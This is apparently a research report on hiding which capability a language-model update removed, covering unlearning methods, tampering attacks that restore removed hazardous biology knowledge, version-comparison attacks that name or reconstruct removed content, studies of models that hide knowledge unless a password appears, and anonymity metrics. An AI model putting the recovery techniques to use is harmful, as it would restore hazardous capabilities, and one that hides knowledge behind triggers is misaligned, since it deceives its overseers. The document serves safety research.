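# Hiding which capabilities a model update removed through batching and decoy changes

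## What a removal is, who observes it and what they could learn

AI developers sometimes alter a language model to remove a dangerous or sensitive capability. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), finds that the model can explain a hazardous laboratory method, and publishes an update without that knowledge. Someone who kept the old weights can look for differences by putting the same questions to both versions or subtracting one set of weights from the other. If little else changed, the differences will point to the method. The new model is safer, but releasing it can help people find the hazardous knowledge in the old one.

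In this report, a *removal* is a change that takes away a capability or knowledge from a model, the *target* is what it takes away, and an *observer* is anyone outside the company who tries to work out the target. The company can make the target harder to identify by *batching*, which means releasing the removal in the same update as many unrelated changes, or by adding *decoys*, which are changes made only to mislead observers. Nobody has published a test of the whole scheme on a capability removed from a frontier model, so the evidence comes from smaller experiments on deleted training data, edited facts and narrow fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset).

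### How developers remove knowledge

The most thorough method is to train a new model on data that never contained the target. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology that could help someone work toward weapons. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier then decided which of those to drop. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data and saw no loss on unrelated subjects. Filtering took under 1% of the computing budget, but retraining takes far more computation. It also changes every weight, so an observer should learn little from subtracting the old weights from the new ones.

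*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) prepares for the removal during training instead. Its method reserves some neurons and attention heads for the target subject, lets text labelled as being about that subject update only those parts, and sets them to zero after training. The paper reports removing biology from a small model (254 million parameters) trained on English Wikipedia. Setting the reserved parts to zero leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If a developer had already published the version with those parts intact, an observer could spot the zeros at once and copy the old values back.

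*Unlearning* avoids retraining. The developer trains the existing model a little further so that it loses the target. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent, the main method proposed in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), reverses the sign of that objective, so each step makes the unwanted text less probable. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ascent changes the model's outputs but leaves its internal representations of the knowledge largely intact, and the whole model can collapse if the developer applies ascent too strongly.

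Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works by changing a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that pass between its layers. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes how the developer picks a layer and a random direction *u*, then fine-tunes the model on two penalties. On hazardous text the penalty is ‖a′ − c·u‖², where a′ is the new model's activation and c is a large constant, which pushes the activations towards a meaningless point. On harmless text it is ‖a′ − a‖², where a is the original model's activation, which keeps those activations close to their original values.

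Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested an earlier form of the method that updated only three layers. The benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. On a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which these averages don't show.

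*Model editing* computes a change to a few weight matrices directly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats a fact as a triple, such as (Michael Jordan, plays, basketball). Its method solves for the weight change that makes the model give a new answer while disturbing the associations already stored in those weights as little as possible. In a model with 6 billion parameters, it spread 10,000 such changes over six layers. The model then gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. The method is meant to insert or correct facts, so a developer using it for a removal would overwrite the true answer with a false or empty one. That presumably works better for a list of discrete facts than for a broad skill.

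Editing and RMU leave the rest of the model nearly unchanged, gradient ascent may or may not, and retraining changes every weight while keeping most behaviour. Developers want a removal method to be precise, but precision also makes the removed capability stand out when someone compares versions.

### How easily removed knowledge comes back

Unlearning often hides knowledge without destroying it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to the biology knowledge of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then tried to restore it. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The attacks recovered more than 30 percentage points on the WMDP biology questions against every method that had left the model useful. A single step recovered more than 25 points for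 six of the eight methods. The table shows some of the paper's results as fractions of the maximum score. Representation rerouting is related to RMU, and TAR was built to withstand tampering.

| Method | Biology questions after removal | After the strongest tampering attack | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
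| RMU | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

TAR held out, but on a model that could hardly keep up a conversation.

An attacker does not need to know the particular facts they want to recover, either. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* summarises experiments in which researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others. The models recovered those other facts too, and no unlearning technique came close to halving accuracy on them. The post concludes that current unlearning is much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information.

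Newer methods resist relearning better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found that three passes of relearning raised accuracy on the removed biology questions from 26% to 51% under a standard method, and that its own method prevented this recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports smaller rebounds on three datasets. These gains are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures, a problem that *TamperBench* (2026) describes in the field in general.

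Filtering the training data is much harder to undo. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The small models of Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to an ordinary level after RMU, 85 to 92 million after filtering, and 92 million after the team's own method.

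### What an observer can see

An observer with *output access* can query a model and read its text, and sometimes the probability it assigns to each possible next token. An observer with *weight access* has the model's parameters, as anyone can with an open-weight release. Either observer may have access to one version of the model or two.

An observer who has the outputs of only one version can only look for odd gaps. Some removal methods leave obvious ones. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that RMU lowers a model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers on the removed subject. If a model writes gibberish about one family of viruses but answers fluently on everything else, that is a strong hint that the subject was removed.

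An observer who has the weights of one version can also fine-tune the model to see what returns, or search its activations for traces of the target. Results on these traces conflict. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of their unlearned models, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), however, found that a linear readout could still recover information about the forgotten data. Whether traces remain probably depends on the unlearning method and on what it was meant to erase.

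Batching and decoys have to withstand *two-version access*. Before large language models were common, *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed that comparing a model's outputs before and after a deletion revealed more reliably than one version alone whether a given record had been in the training data. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) assumed access to both versions' weights and recovered features of the deleted samples.

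*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes two realistic ways to compare a language model before and after an update. People who fine-tune open-weight models keep old snapshots, and people who query a closed model may have saved the probabilities it returned before the update. The second way is more limited, because once the company retires the old version, the observer has only the answers to questions they had already asked. Open-weight models do not have this limit, since no developer can recall every copy. By comparing versions, Wu and colleagues recovered deleted text even when they had retrained the model without it.

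### The fact, the subject and the content

A developer might want to hide that a removal happened, which subject it concerned, or exactly what content was removed. Developers already treat these as separate secrets. Several frontier developers have said publicly that they filter harmful material out of their training data, but as O'Brien and colleagues point out, none gives precise details of what they filtered. The makers of some biological models go further and name the subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples: Evo 2, whose training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and ESM3-open, which leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

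Content is the hardest of the three to recover. The attack by Wu and colleagues reconstructs deleted passages, but it assumes that the attacker already has the beginning of each one, by default the first half. Someone who has no idea what the passages were about cannot use this attack.

Batching and decoys therefore mainly protect the subject of a removal. An observer starts with a *candidate set*, the list of targets that seem possible, and examines the update to rule some of them out. The targets that remain form the *anonymity set*, which the developer wants to keep large. A correct guess reveals more when the listed targets are more specific. Learning that the target was something in biology reveals very little, but learning that it was a particular step in growing a particular pathogen reveals nearly everything.

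### Reasons to hide a removal, and reasons not to

A removal can reveal which subjects are dangerous. Li and colleagues faced a similar problem when choosing questions for the WMDP benchmark. They write that not every area of dual-use biology can be listed publicly, and they withheld 122 biosecurity questions from the release because these contained sensitive information. A list of removed subjects would expose the same kind of information, and would also show that a real model had been capable enough in those subjects to worry its developer.

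People who kept an old copy of the model can also use the removal as a guide to what is worth extracting from it, since most of what an open-weight model contains is harmless. Or an attacker can take the new version and restore the target by fine-tuning. Secrecy offers limited protection against this. The adversarial fine-tuning runs of Che and colleagues used biology papers, so an attacker would have had to know that biology was the subject. But O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to make one family of unlearning methods rapidly ineffective, and an attacker can do that without knowing the target. The same fine-tuning did not affect their filtered models, so hiding the subject helps more when the removal itself is hard to reverse.

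The last reason is that a series of removals shows a company's policy on which capabilities to allow, what its private tests found, and perhaps which legal demands or government requests it has met. A company may have good or bad reasons for keeping this secret.

Users, however, have a claim to know what was removed. Removing a capability also removes related knowledge, as the lost virology and computer security show, and a student or network defender who gets a wrong answer cannot tell that the gap is deliberate. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggest serving the unrestricted model to approved people such as virology researchers, but those people can apply only if they know the restriction exists. Decoys could make matters worse. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* warns that false facts planted in a model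 may mislead its users. Legal requirements aside, regulators who must judge whether a model is safe may also be entitled to know what its developer removed, though the developer can tell them in confidence.

Outsiders often already know what was removed or can easily guess it. The makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open published their exclusions, so a decoy would fool nobody. Even without an announcement, biology is an easy first guess, because Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published warnings about their models' potential to help with biological or chemical weapons or with similar harms. Concealment helps more when the removed capability is narrow and outsiders would not have thought of it. It does not stop someone who already wants the hazardous laboratory method and still has the old weights, because that person can ask the old model.

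## How an observer identifies what was removed

An observer can often tell that a developer removed something from a model without being able to tell what it was. With common unlearning methods, the new model's answers to ordinary questions can be enough to reveal the removal. To identify a narrow target, the observer also needs either the new model's weights or some record of how the old model behaved. Recovering the removed text usually requires both versions of the model and a good idea of where to look.

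### Detecting that a removal happened

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell unlearned language models from their originals. They asked both kinds of model questions about the removed hazardous subjects (from WMDP) and general questions (from MMLU), then labelled each response with the kind of model that produced it. Some classifiers used the text of the responses, and others used the pre-logit activations, the last vector a model computes before converting it into a probability for each possible next token.

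An observer can easily detect unlearning by asking about the removed subject, because unlearned models answer those questions very differently from the original models. Detection accuracy also exceeded 90% on questions unrelated to the removal, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models than in smaller ones.

How much evidence of unlearning appears in the text depends on the method. The team tested RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers, as gradient ascent does. NPO's penalty on each such answer is (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the probability the new model gives the answer, p₀ is the probability the original gave it, and β is a constant. The penalty shrinks towards zero as p falls, so NPO's training updates weaken, while gradient ascent would keep lowering p. NPO still changes how the model writes about everything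 else enough for a classifier to detect the change in plain text.

RMU is harder to detect from text because one of its two penalties keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. Answers to ordinary questions therefore read much as they did before, and the trace is mainly in the activations. Chen and colleagues looked for it by projecting activations onto the direction in which they vary most. With NPO, the values from the original and unlearned models had shifted apart by the final layer. With RMU, they found no such shift at the final layer but did find one at layer 13 of Yi-34B. An observer who sees only text may therefore miss an RMU removal that someone with the weights would catch.

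The classifiers may be detecting damage to the model more than the removal itself. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) studied models that hide what they know about a harmless subject, such as athletes or wars, unless the prompt contains a password. Some were further trained to do this with algorithms borrowed from unlearning, and others were only instructed to. The researchers then tested a classifier on short stories by a model that was new to it, hiding a subject that was also new to it. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time about the trained models but usually failed on the instructed ones. Even a classifier trained on the tested model's own stories was right at most 73% of the time about instructed models. The trained models also wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, averaging 228 distinct three-word sequences against 314 for the instructed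 models, and Ashok and colleagues think this explains the gap. If so, a removal method that damages the model less would be harder to detect.

Anyone who screened models at random with a 90% accurate classifier would also get mostly false alarms. If one published model in 20 has undergone unlearning, and the classifier errs equally often in both directions, then out of 1,000 models it would flag 45 correctly and 95 wrongly. An observer who studies one company's update may have better grounds for suspicion, but the classifiers learned to separate unlearned models from untouched ones. A normal update that adds languages or improves coding also changes how a model writes, so telling whether an update included a removal is probably harder.

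### Naming the target

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested whether an observer could identify what a model had unlearned. They made 258 unlearned models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Most of them had unlearned the answer to a single question, such as where a certain author was born. Some of the questions were about 200 invented authors, whom the team had taught the model about by fine-tuning. Others were about 200 real celebrities the model already knew from its original training.

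The team used gradient difference, an unlearning method that combines gradient ascent on the target with ordinary training on the facts to be kept. They confined the changes to a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added alongside the original weights, which stay fixed.

In the Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks (FUMA) test, the observer receives an unlearned model and a list of questions without their answers. Exactly one is the target, and the observer ranks the questions from most to least suspicious. The table shows how often different methods ranked the target first among five questions. The loss on a question is high when the model gives the question's words a low probability.

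| What the observer has | What the observer computes | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random guess | 0.20 |
| Text from the new version | GPT-4's judgement of which answer looks unlearned | 0.23 |
| Token probabilities from the new version | Loss on each question | 0.20 |
| Token probabilities from both versions | Change in loss on each question | 0.49 |
| Weights of the new version | Size of the gradient | 0.41 |
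| Weights of the new version, with a separate adapter | Gradient in the adapter divided by gradient elsewhere | 0.99 |

The models' text revealed little about what was removed, because the unlearned models still gave plausible but wrong answers. Loss alone did not identify the target either, because some questions, such as those containing an unusual name, get a high loss from any model. Subtracting the old model's loss cancels most of this difference in difficulty, and the target then tends to be the question whose loss rose most. An observer can make this comparison without the weights if they saved the old model's probabilities for that question.

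Someone who can query two versions of an image classifier has the same advantage. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained classifiers without 5% of their training images, then compared how confident the old and new versions were in the correct label of other images. For one of the models, they could tell with 91% accuracy whether an image had been in the training set, compared with 82% or 83% using the confidence of either version alone. The method works because a removal disturbs a model's predictions on unfamiliar images more than on images it has memorised. However, the attack identifies images that stayed in the training set, so it doesn't show what the developer removed.

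The strongest methods in the table use gradients, which measure how strongly the loss would respond to small changes in the weights. Gradient difference raises the loss on one question while holding it steady on neighbouring questions, so the target ends up on a steep local bump in the loss. FUMA measured this directly. Before unlearning, the loss was no more sharply curved around the targets than around other questions. Afterwards, it was sharper around the targets by 0.24 standard deviations on average. Dividing the adapter's gradient by the gradient in the other weights works much better than using gradient size alone, presumably because the division cancels out how hard each question is in general.

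Adding candidates hardly helped to hide the target. With 1,000 candidate questions, the gradient ratio still ranked the target first 98% of the time, while the best loss-based method ranked it first 0% of the time with only 50. The ratio did equally well when all five candidates were about the same person.

Deepak and colleagues then withheld the list of questions from the observer. The observer started with the celebrities' names, used the gradient ratio to pick the three most suspicious, and scored every question about those three. This found the exact target among 2,878 possible questions in 27 of 30 models. An observer who can list the plausible subjects therefore doesn't need to guess the fact in advance.

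#### Why thorough removals are easier to find

The target became easier to find as unlearning continued. Over several hundred further passes, the margin by which the target outscored the next candidate grew almost sevenfold. Each pass raises the loss on the same question and pushes the same adapter weights further, while the loss on neighbouring questions stays the same. Stopping early would not have hidden the target, because the gradient ratio ranked it first at every stage of this experiment, including early stages when models still tended to give the original answer.

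Unlearning more facts about one person had an even larger effect. When the team removed 20 facts about an invented author instead of one, the margin grew almost twentyfold. Related facts probably share some of the same weights, so erasing each one adds to the trace left by the others. FUMA also cites earlier findings that knowledge that appears often in training data is harder to erase and may need stronger updates.

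This is a problem for a developer who wants to remove a capability, because doing so takes many examples on one subject. But it isn't evidence against batching, because all 20 facts concerned the same author, while a batch would mix the target with changes on unrelated subjects.

The success rate of 0.99 also depends on telling the adapter apart from the original weights. If a developer merges the two before releasing the model, someone with only the new version might do little better than the 0.33 that FUMA's observer achieved using gradients from the original weights alone. But anyone who kept the old weights can subtract them from the new ones to recover the adapter's contribution.

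#### Removing several things together

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some early evidence on what happens when a developer removes several things together. The researchers tried to identify which classes a ten-class image classifier had forgotten, without access to the old version. In one attack, the observer starts from random noise and alters it until the model assigns it to a given class with as much confidence as possible. The model reaches lower confidence for a class it has forgotten than for one it still recognises. An observer with the weights can calculate how to alter the noise, while one with only output access has to use trial and error.

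When a model had forgotten one of ten classes, this attack correctly sorted about 98% of classes into forgotten and retained with access to the model's weights, and about 78% with access to its outputs. The paper compares these figures with a 50% rate for random guessing, which makes the 78% look better than it is. An observer who said that nothing had been removed would have scored 90%, because nine of the ten classes were retained.

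The attack became less accurate as the number of forgotten classes grew. On pictures of house numbers, the version that used the model's weights became much less accurate once the model had forgotten more than four classes, and the version that used its outputs became much less accurate after seven. One likely reason is that the observer looks for classes with unusually low confidence, and low confidence is no longer unusual when many classes have it.

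Another attack by Zheng and colleagues stayed accurate however many classes the model had forgotten. The observer needs sample pictures from each class, trains small reference models on them, and compares the final-layer weights of these models with those of the updated model. References trained on forgotten classes resemble the updated model less. Removing several capabilities at once can therefore defeat an observer who looks for outliers but still fail against one who can check each candidate separately.

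### Recovering the removed text

Retraining without the target should avoid the local bump that gradient difference leaves, because nothing pushes the loss up on purpose. But the old version still fits the removed text better than the new one does. Wu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, use that difference to reconstruct the text one token at a time. Let p be the probability that the old version gives a possible next token, and p′ the probability that the new version gives it. The attack scores each token by

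log q = log p′ + w (log p − log p′).

With w = 1, this returns the old model's prediction. A larger w moves the score past the old model's, further from the new model's. The team used w = 1.4 for Llama 2 and w = 2.0 for Phi-1.5, a smaller model.

Suppose the old version gives the correct next word a probability of 0.20 and the new version gives it 0.05, while both give a wrong word 0.30. The old version alone would choose the wrong word. With w = 2, each word's score is proportional to p²/p′, which is 0.8 for the correct word and 0.3 for the wrong one. A filter discards tokens that have an extremely low probability under the old version, because dividing by a tiny p′ could otherwise give nonsense the highest score.

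The table shows how often, in percent, the observer could complete a removed text exactly from its first half, for news articles and biology papers.

| Model and removed text | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, news | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2, news | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Phi-1.5, biology | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2, biology | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

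Comparing the old and new versions helped the observer much more with Phi-1.5 than with Llama 2. On news, the observer could recover most of the same text from Llama 2 using the old version alone. The advantage also shrank when the old model had trained on the text for longer and memorised more of it. Another test simulated an observer who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth and wanted the rest of a synthetic medical record. Exact recovery rose from 14% with the old version alone to 21% with both.

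"Retraining" in these experiments means fine-tuning the same pretrained model again, not training a new one from scratch. The team fine-tuned one copy on the whole dataset and another on the 90% that remained after the deletion, so the two versions differed in little besides the deleted text. If a developer repeated all of pretraining, the versions would probably also differ in many accidental ways, which would make the effects of the deletion harder to identify.

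Wu and colleagues also tried to protect the deleted news by adding unrelated text on subjects such as law and physics to the new version's training. Even ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text only slightly reduced the attack's success, probably because the attack works passage by passage. Extra training on physics hardly changes which word either version predicts next when given the first half of a news story. This suggests that batching does little to protect particular passages. It is much weaker evidence about whether batching can hide the subject of the deleted text, because this observer already knew the subject.

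Other attacks depend less on knowing how the removed text begins. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) describes one in which an observer queries the model before and after unlearning to check whether a given text was among those removed, and another in which an observer with access to the weights searches for the removed text by optimisation.

### From single facts to capabilities

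These experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier systems. Deepak and colleagues lacked the computing power to go beyond 7 billion parameters, and gave up on Phi-1.5 because it produced nonsense after unlearning. There is no sign so far that larger models hide the traces better. Chen and colleagues found that they hide them less well, and Ashok and colleagues could detect further training at every size they tried between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. But both results are about detecting that a model was changed, and identifying what was removed might depend on model size in a different way.

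FUMA's main results also come from one unlearning method applied through adapters. The gradient ratio worked equally well with small and large adapters. The team takes this as a hint that it would also work for unlearning that changes all the weights, but they did not test that. RMU and model editing change a model in other ways, so an observer would look for other traces, such as the pattern an edit leaves in the weight change.

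*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that after a language model unlearned one example, it could usually still answer questions from similar examples well. To remove a capability rather than a single fact, a developer therefore has to remove many related facts and skills together, which leaves a much larger footprint than anything in FUMA's main test.

When a removal changes the model that much, an observer may not need gradients. Anyone who ran the WMDP and MMLU questions on a model before and after the RMU removal by Li and colleagues would see that it involved biology, because accuracy fell sharply on the biology questions but barely changed on MMLU. Chen and colleagues also found that simple statistics of a model's output could help tell whether a question belonged to the removed material. FUMA's finding that text reveals almost nothing about what was removed probably holds only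 for very small removals.

Capabilities are easier to hide in another respect. FUMA's observer knew that exactly one fact in the pool was missing. A real observer doesn't know how many capabilities an update removed and has to compile their own list of candidates. There is no complete list of dangerous capabilities, and each can be described broadly or in fine detail. An observer who tests a hundred areas of biology may find the right area but never think to test the specific laboratory method that worried the developer.

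## How to measure whether a removal is hidden

One way to measure how well an update hides its target is to count the candidates, meaning the capabilities that an observer who has studied the update still thinks it might have removed. Privacy researchers have used a similar count since about 2002 to protect people in published records. But even when the count is large, the observer may have an easy guess if all the candidates concern the same subject or one is much more likely than the others. A useful test therefore also measures how likely the observer thinks each candidate is and how often the observer guesses right.

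### Hiding among k changes

*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) starts from a case in which removing names from medical records did not make them anonymous. The agency that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees had given the records to researchers without names. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars and matched it to the records by birth date, sex and ZIP code. The governor, William Weld, was one of six voters with his birth date. Three of the six were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so anyone with both the list and the records could pick out his.

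A *quasi-identifier* is a set of attributes that also appear in outside sources and together can single someone out. A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifier values appears in at least k rows. Publishers usually achieve this by making values less precise, for example by giving a birth year instead of a full birth date. Someone who knows only a person's quasi-identifier can then narrow the search to no fewer than k rows, so they have at most a 1/k chance of picking the right one.

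In a model update, each row is one change. The quasi-identifier is everything the observer can measure about a change, such as how far it moved the weights or how much it lowered accuracy. The target is k-anonymous if at least k − 1 other changes match it on all these measurements.

This only works if the developer knows what the observer can measure. Sweeney makes the same assumption about publishers of records, and warns that people become easier to identify when a publisher gets it wrong. For example, a developer who checked only the text FUMA's unlearned models produced would have thought the target was well hidden, although the gradient ratio revealed it.

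### When all the changes share a subject

*ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, showed that a k-anonymous table can still reveal sensitive information about a person. In their example, Alice knows that her 31-year-old neighbour Bob is in a hospital's table of patients. Four rows fit him, and all four list cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without knowing which row is his. This is the *homogeneity* problem, and it need not be rare. In a table of 60,000 people with three equally common conditions, sorted into groups of five, about one group in 81 would have the same condition throughout, which exposes about 740 people. Even the small table that Sweeney used to illustrate k-anonymity has two groups, out of five, with only one diagnosis each.

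A batch of 20 removals that all concern virology fails in the same way, because an observer can tell that the subject was virology even without knowing which of the 20 worried the developer. Developers could easily make this mistake, because someone who finds one hazardous method in a model is likely to remove related methods at the same time.

The proposed remedy, *ℓ-diversity*, requires every group of matching rows to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the secret attribute. For an update, this means that changes that look alike should cover at least ℓ subjects, and no single subject should dominate.

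Counting subjects can still mislead if the subjects are closely related. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) gives the example of a group of three patients with a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer. Anyone who knows that Bob is in the group learns that he has a stomach problem, even though the diagnoses differ. Similarly, a batch of removals from virology, bacteriology and toxicology points to hazardous biology. The paper's rule, t-closeness, requires the mix of values in each group to be close to the mix in the whole table, and can treat similar values as near to each other. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be a batch whose mix of subjects resembles that of its ordinary updates.

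### When one change is far more plausible

Background knowledge can also defeat k-anonymity. In another example from Machanavajjhala and colleagues, Alice narrows her friend Umeko's record to four rows, of which two list heart disease and two list a viral infection. Umeko is Japanese, and Alice knows that heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so she concludes that Umeko almost certainly has a viral infection.

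An observer of a model update can reason in the same way. Suppose an update removes a method for growing a pathogen and also changes 19 facts about films. The observer can identify all 20 changes, and nothing in the weights or outputs shows which one the developer wanted to hide. The observer can still ask which of them a developer would bother to hide. If *w* is how plausible each change is as a target, the probability that change *i* is the target is

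pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₂₀).

If the observer thinks the pathogen method is 31 times as plausible a target as any one of the 19 film facts, the method's probability of being the target is 31/50, or 0.62. A real observer would probably put it much higher. The developer could reduce this probability to 0.05 by replacing the film facts with 19 changes that look as dangerous as the target, but would need to change 589 film facts to get the same result.

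ℓ-diversity gives some protection against background knowledge even when the publisher doesn't know what the reader knows. If a group has ℓ well-represented values, the reader needs ℓ − 1 damaging facts to rule out all but one. But as Machanavajjhala and colleagues accept, no publisher can release useful data and also guard against every possible piece of background knowledge. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what is published, avoids having to guess what the observer knows.

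A correct guess may also come from background knowledge rather than from the update. An observer who was already 60% sure that a company would remove something in biology, and is 62% sure after studying the update, has learned very little from it. A test should therefore compare the observer's success with that of someone who has the same public information but has not seen the update.

### Entropy and the best guess

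Research on anonymous email produced a measure that accounts for some suspects being more likely than others. *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity* (Serjantov and Danezis, 2002) studies mixes, which are servers that collect messages and forward them in random order to hide who sent what. One kind of mix holds back a few randomly chosen messages each round, so any message that ever entered might still be inside. The anonymity set, meaning everyone who could have sent a given message, therefore includes everyone who has ever used the mix. It grows without limit, even though most of those people are very unlikely to have sent the message.

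Serjantov and Danezis replaced the count with entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability the observer gives to each candidate. H is roughly the number of bits of information that the observer still needs to identify the right one. It is zero when the observer is certain and log₂ N when all N candidates are equally likely. The *effective set size*, 2^H, converts this back into a number of candidates: it is how many equally likely candidates would leave the observer just as uncertain.

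One precise version of ℓ-diversity uses the same formula and requires every group to have an effective number of values of at least ℓ. A group of four patients, one with heart disease, one with a viral infection and two with cancer, has three conditions but an effective number of only 2.8.

In *Towards measuring anonymity*, Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002) independently proposed a similar measure, but divided H by its maximum, log₂ N, to get a score between 0 and 1. They tentatively suggested 0.8 as the lowest acceptable score. A developer should not rely on this score alone, because it can be the same when an observer's chances of guessing correctly are very different. Two candidates with probabilities of 75% and 25% score about 0.8, and an observer's first guess would be right 75% of the time. Ten candidates also score about 0.8 if three have probabilities of 25% each and the other seven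 split the remaining 25% equally, but the first guess would then be right only 25% of the time.

*Min-entropy* measures the best guess directly, as −log₂ of the highest probability the observer gives any candidate. Smith (2011) surveys a theory of information leakage built on it. The table compares min-entropy with ordinary entropy in three cases. The second has the same probabilities as the pathogen method and the film facts, and the third comes from Tóth, Hornák and Vajda's *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*.

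| Candidates | Entropy (bits) | Effective size | Min-entropy (bits) | First guess right | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, all equally likely | 4.32 | 20 | 4.32 | 5% | 25% |
| 20, one at 0.62 and the others at 0.02 | 2.57 | 6 | 0.69 | 62% | 70% |
| 101, one at 0.50 and the others at 0.005 | 4.32 | 20 | 1.00 | 50% | 52% |

In the second case, the update still contains 20 changes, but its effective size is only about 6. Even that overstates how well the target is hidden, since the first guess is right 62% of the time. The third case has the same entropy as 20 equally likely candidates, yet the first guess is ten times as likely to succeed. Tóth and colleagues therefore argue for limiting the highest probability any candidate can have. If that limit is Θ, entropy must be at least log₂(1/Θ). High entropy, however, can still leave one candidate much more likely than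 the rest.

Entropy is still useful because it reflects the whole spread of probabilities, while min-entropy reflects only the most likely candidate. An observer who kept the old weights can query the old model about each candidate in turn, starting with the most suspicious. The observer would reach the target after about 5 guesses on average in the second case and 26 in the third. The first guess matters most when following up a candidate takes a lot of work, and the whole spread matters when it takes little.

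All these calculations use the observer's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If a decoy convinces an observer that a company removed something in chemistry when the target was in biology, entropy will be close to zero even though the target is well hidden. Entropy is a fair measure of concealment only if the observer is well calibrated, meaning that candidates given a 60% probability are the target about 60% of the time. A test of decoys should therefore measure both how often the observer guesses correctly and how confident the observer is.

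### A protocol for testing concealment

A test should begin by stating what access the observer has. Díaz and colleagues warn that a measurement of anonymity stops being valid if the assumed attacker changes, and this holds for language models too. Sun, Luo and colleagues (*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, 2026) tried to work out which facts a developer had edited by comparing a model before and after. With 100 facts edited at once in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found 99% of the names those facts were about using both sets of weights, but 68% using only both versions' token probabilities. A developer that releases weights should test against an observer who has both sets.

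Outsiders who don't know the target should then draw up the list of candidates from public information, and the developer should record how often the list includes the target. This would be more realistic than the test by Sun and colleagues, who gave their observer a list of 2,000 names that always included the edited ones, so the observer never had to think of the right name. If the outsiders' list includes the target in 40% of trials and the observer then picks it out in 90% of those, the overall success rate is 36%.

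The testers should also fix the list's level of detail in advance, because splitting every entry into eight equally likely parts adds three bits of entropy without hiding the subject any better.

The test should assume that the observer knows the developer uses batching or decoys and how it chooses them, but not the random choices behind this particular update. Otherwise the protection could vanish as soon as an employee describes the method. Machanavajjhala and colleagues similarly assume that a reader knows the publisher has made the table vaguer, and what values each column can take. Sun and colleagues proposed a decoy defence but tested it against attacks designed for undefended edits. Their results show how well decoys work against an observer who has not adapted to them, and one who has might do better.

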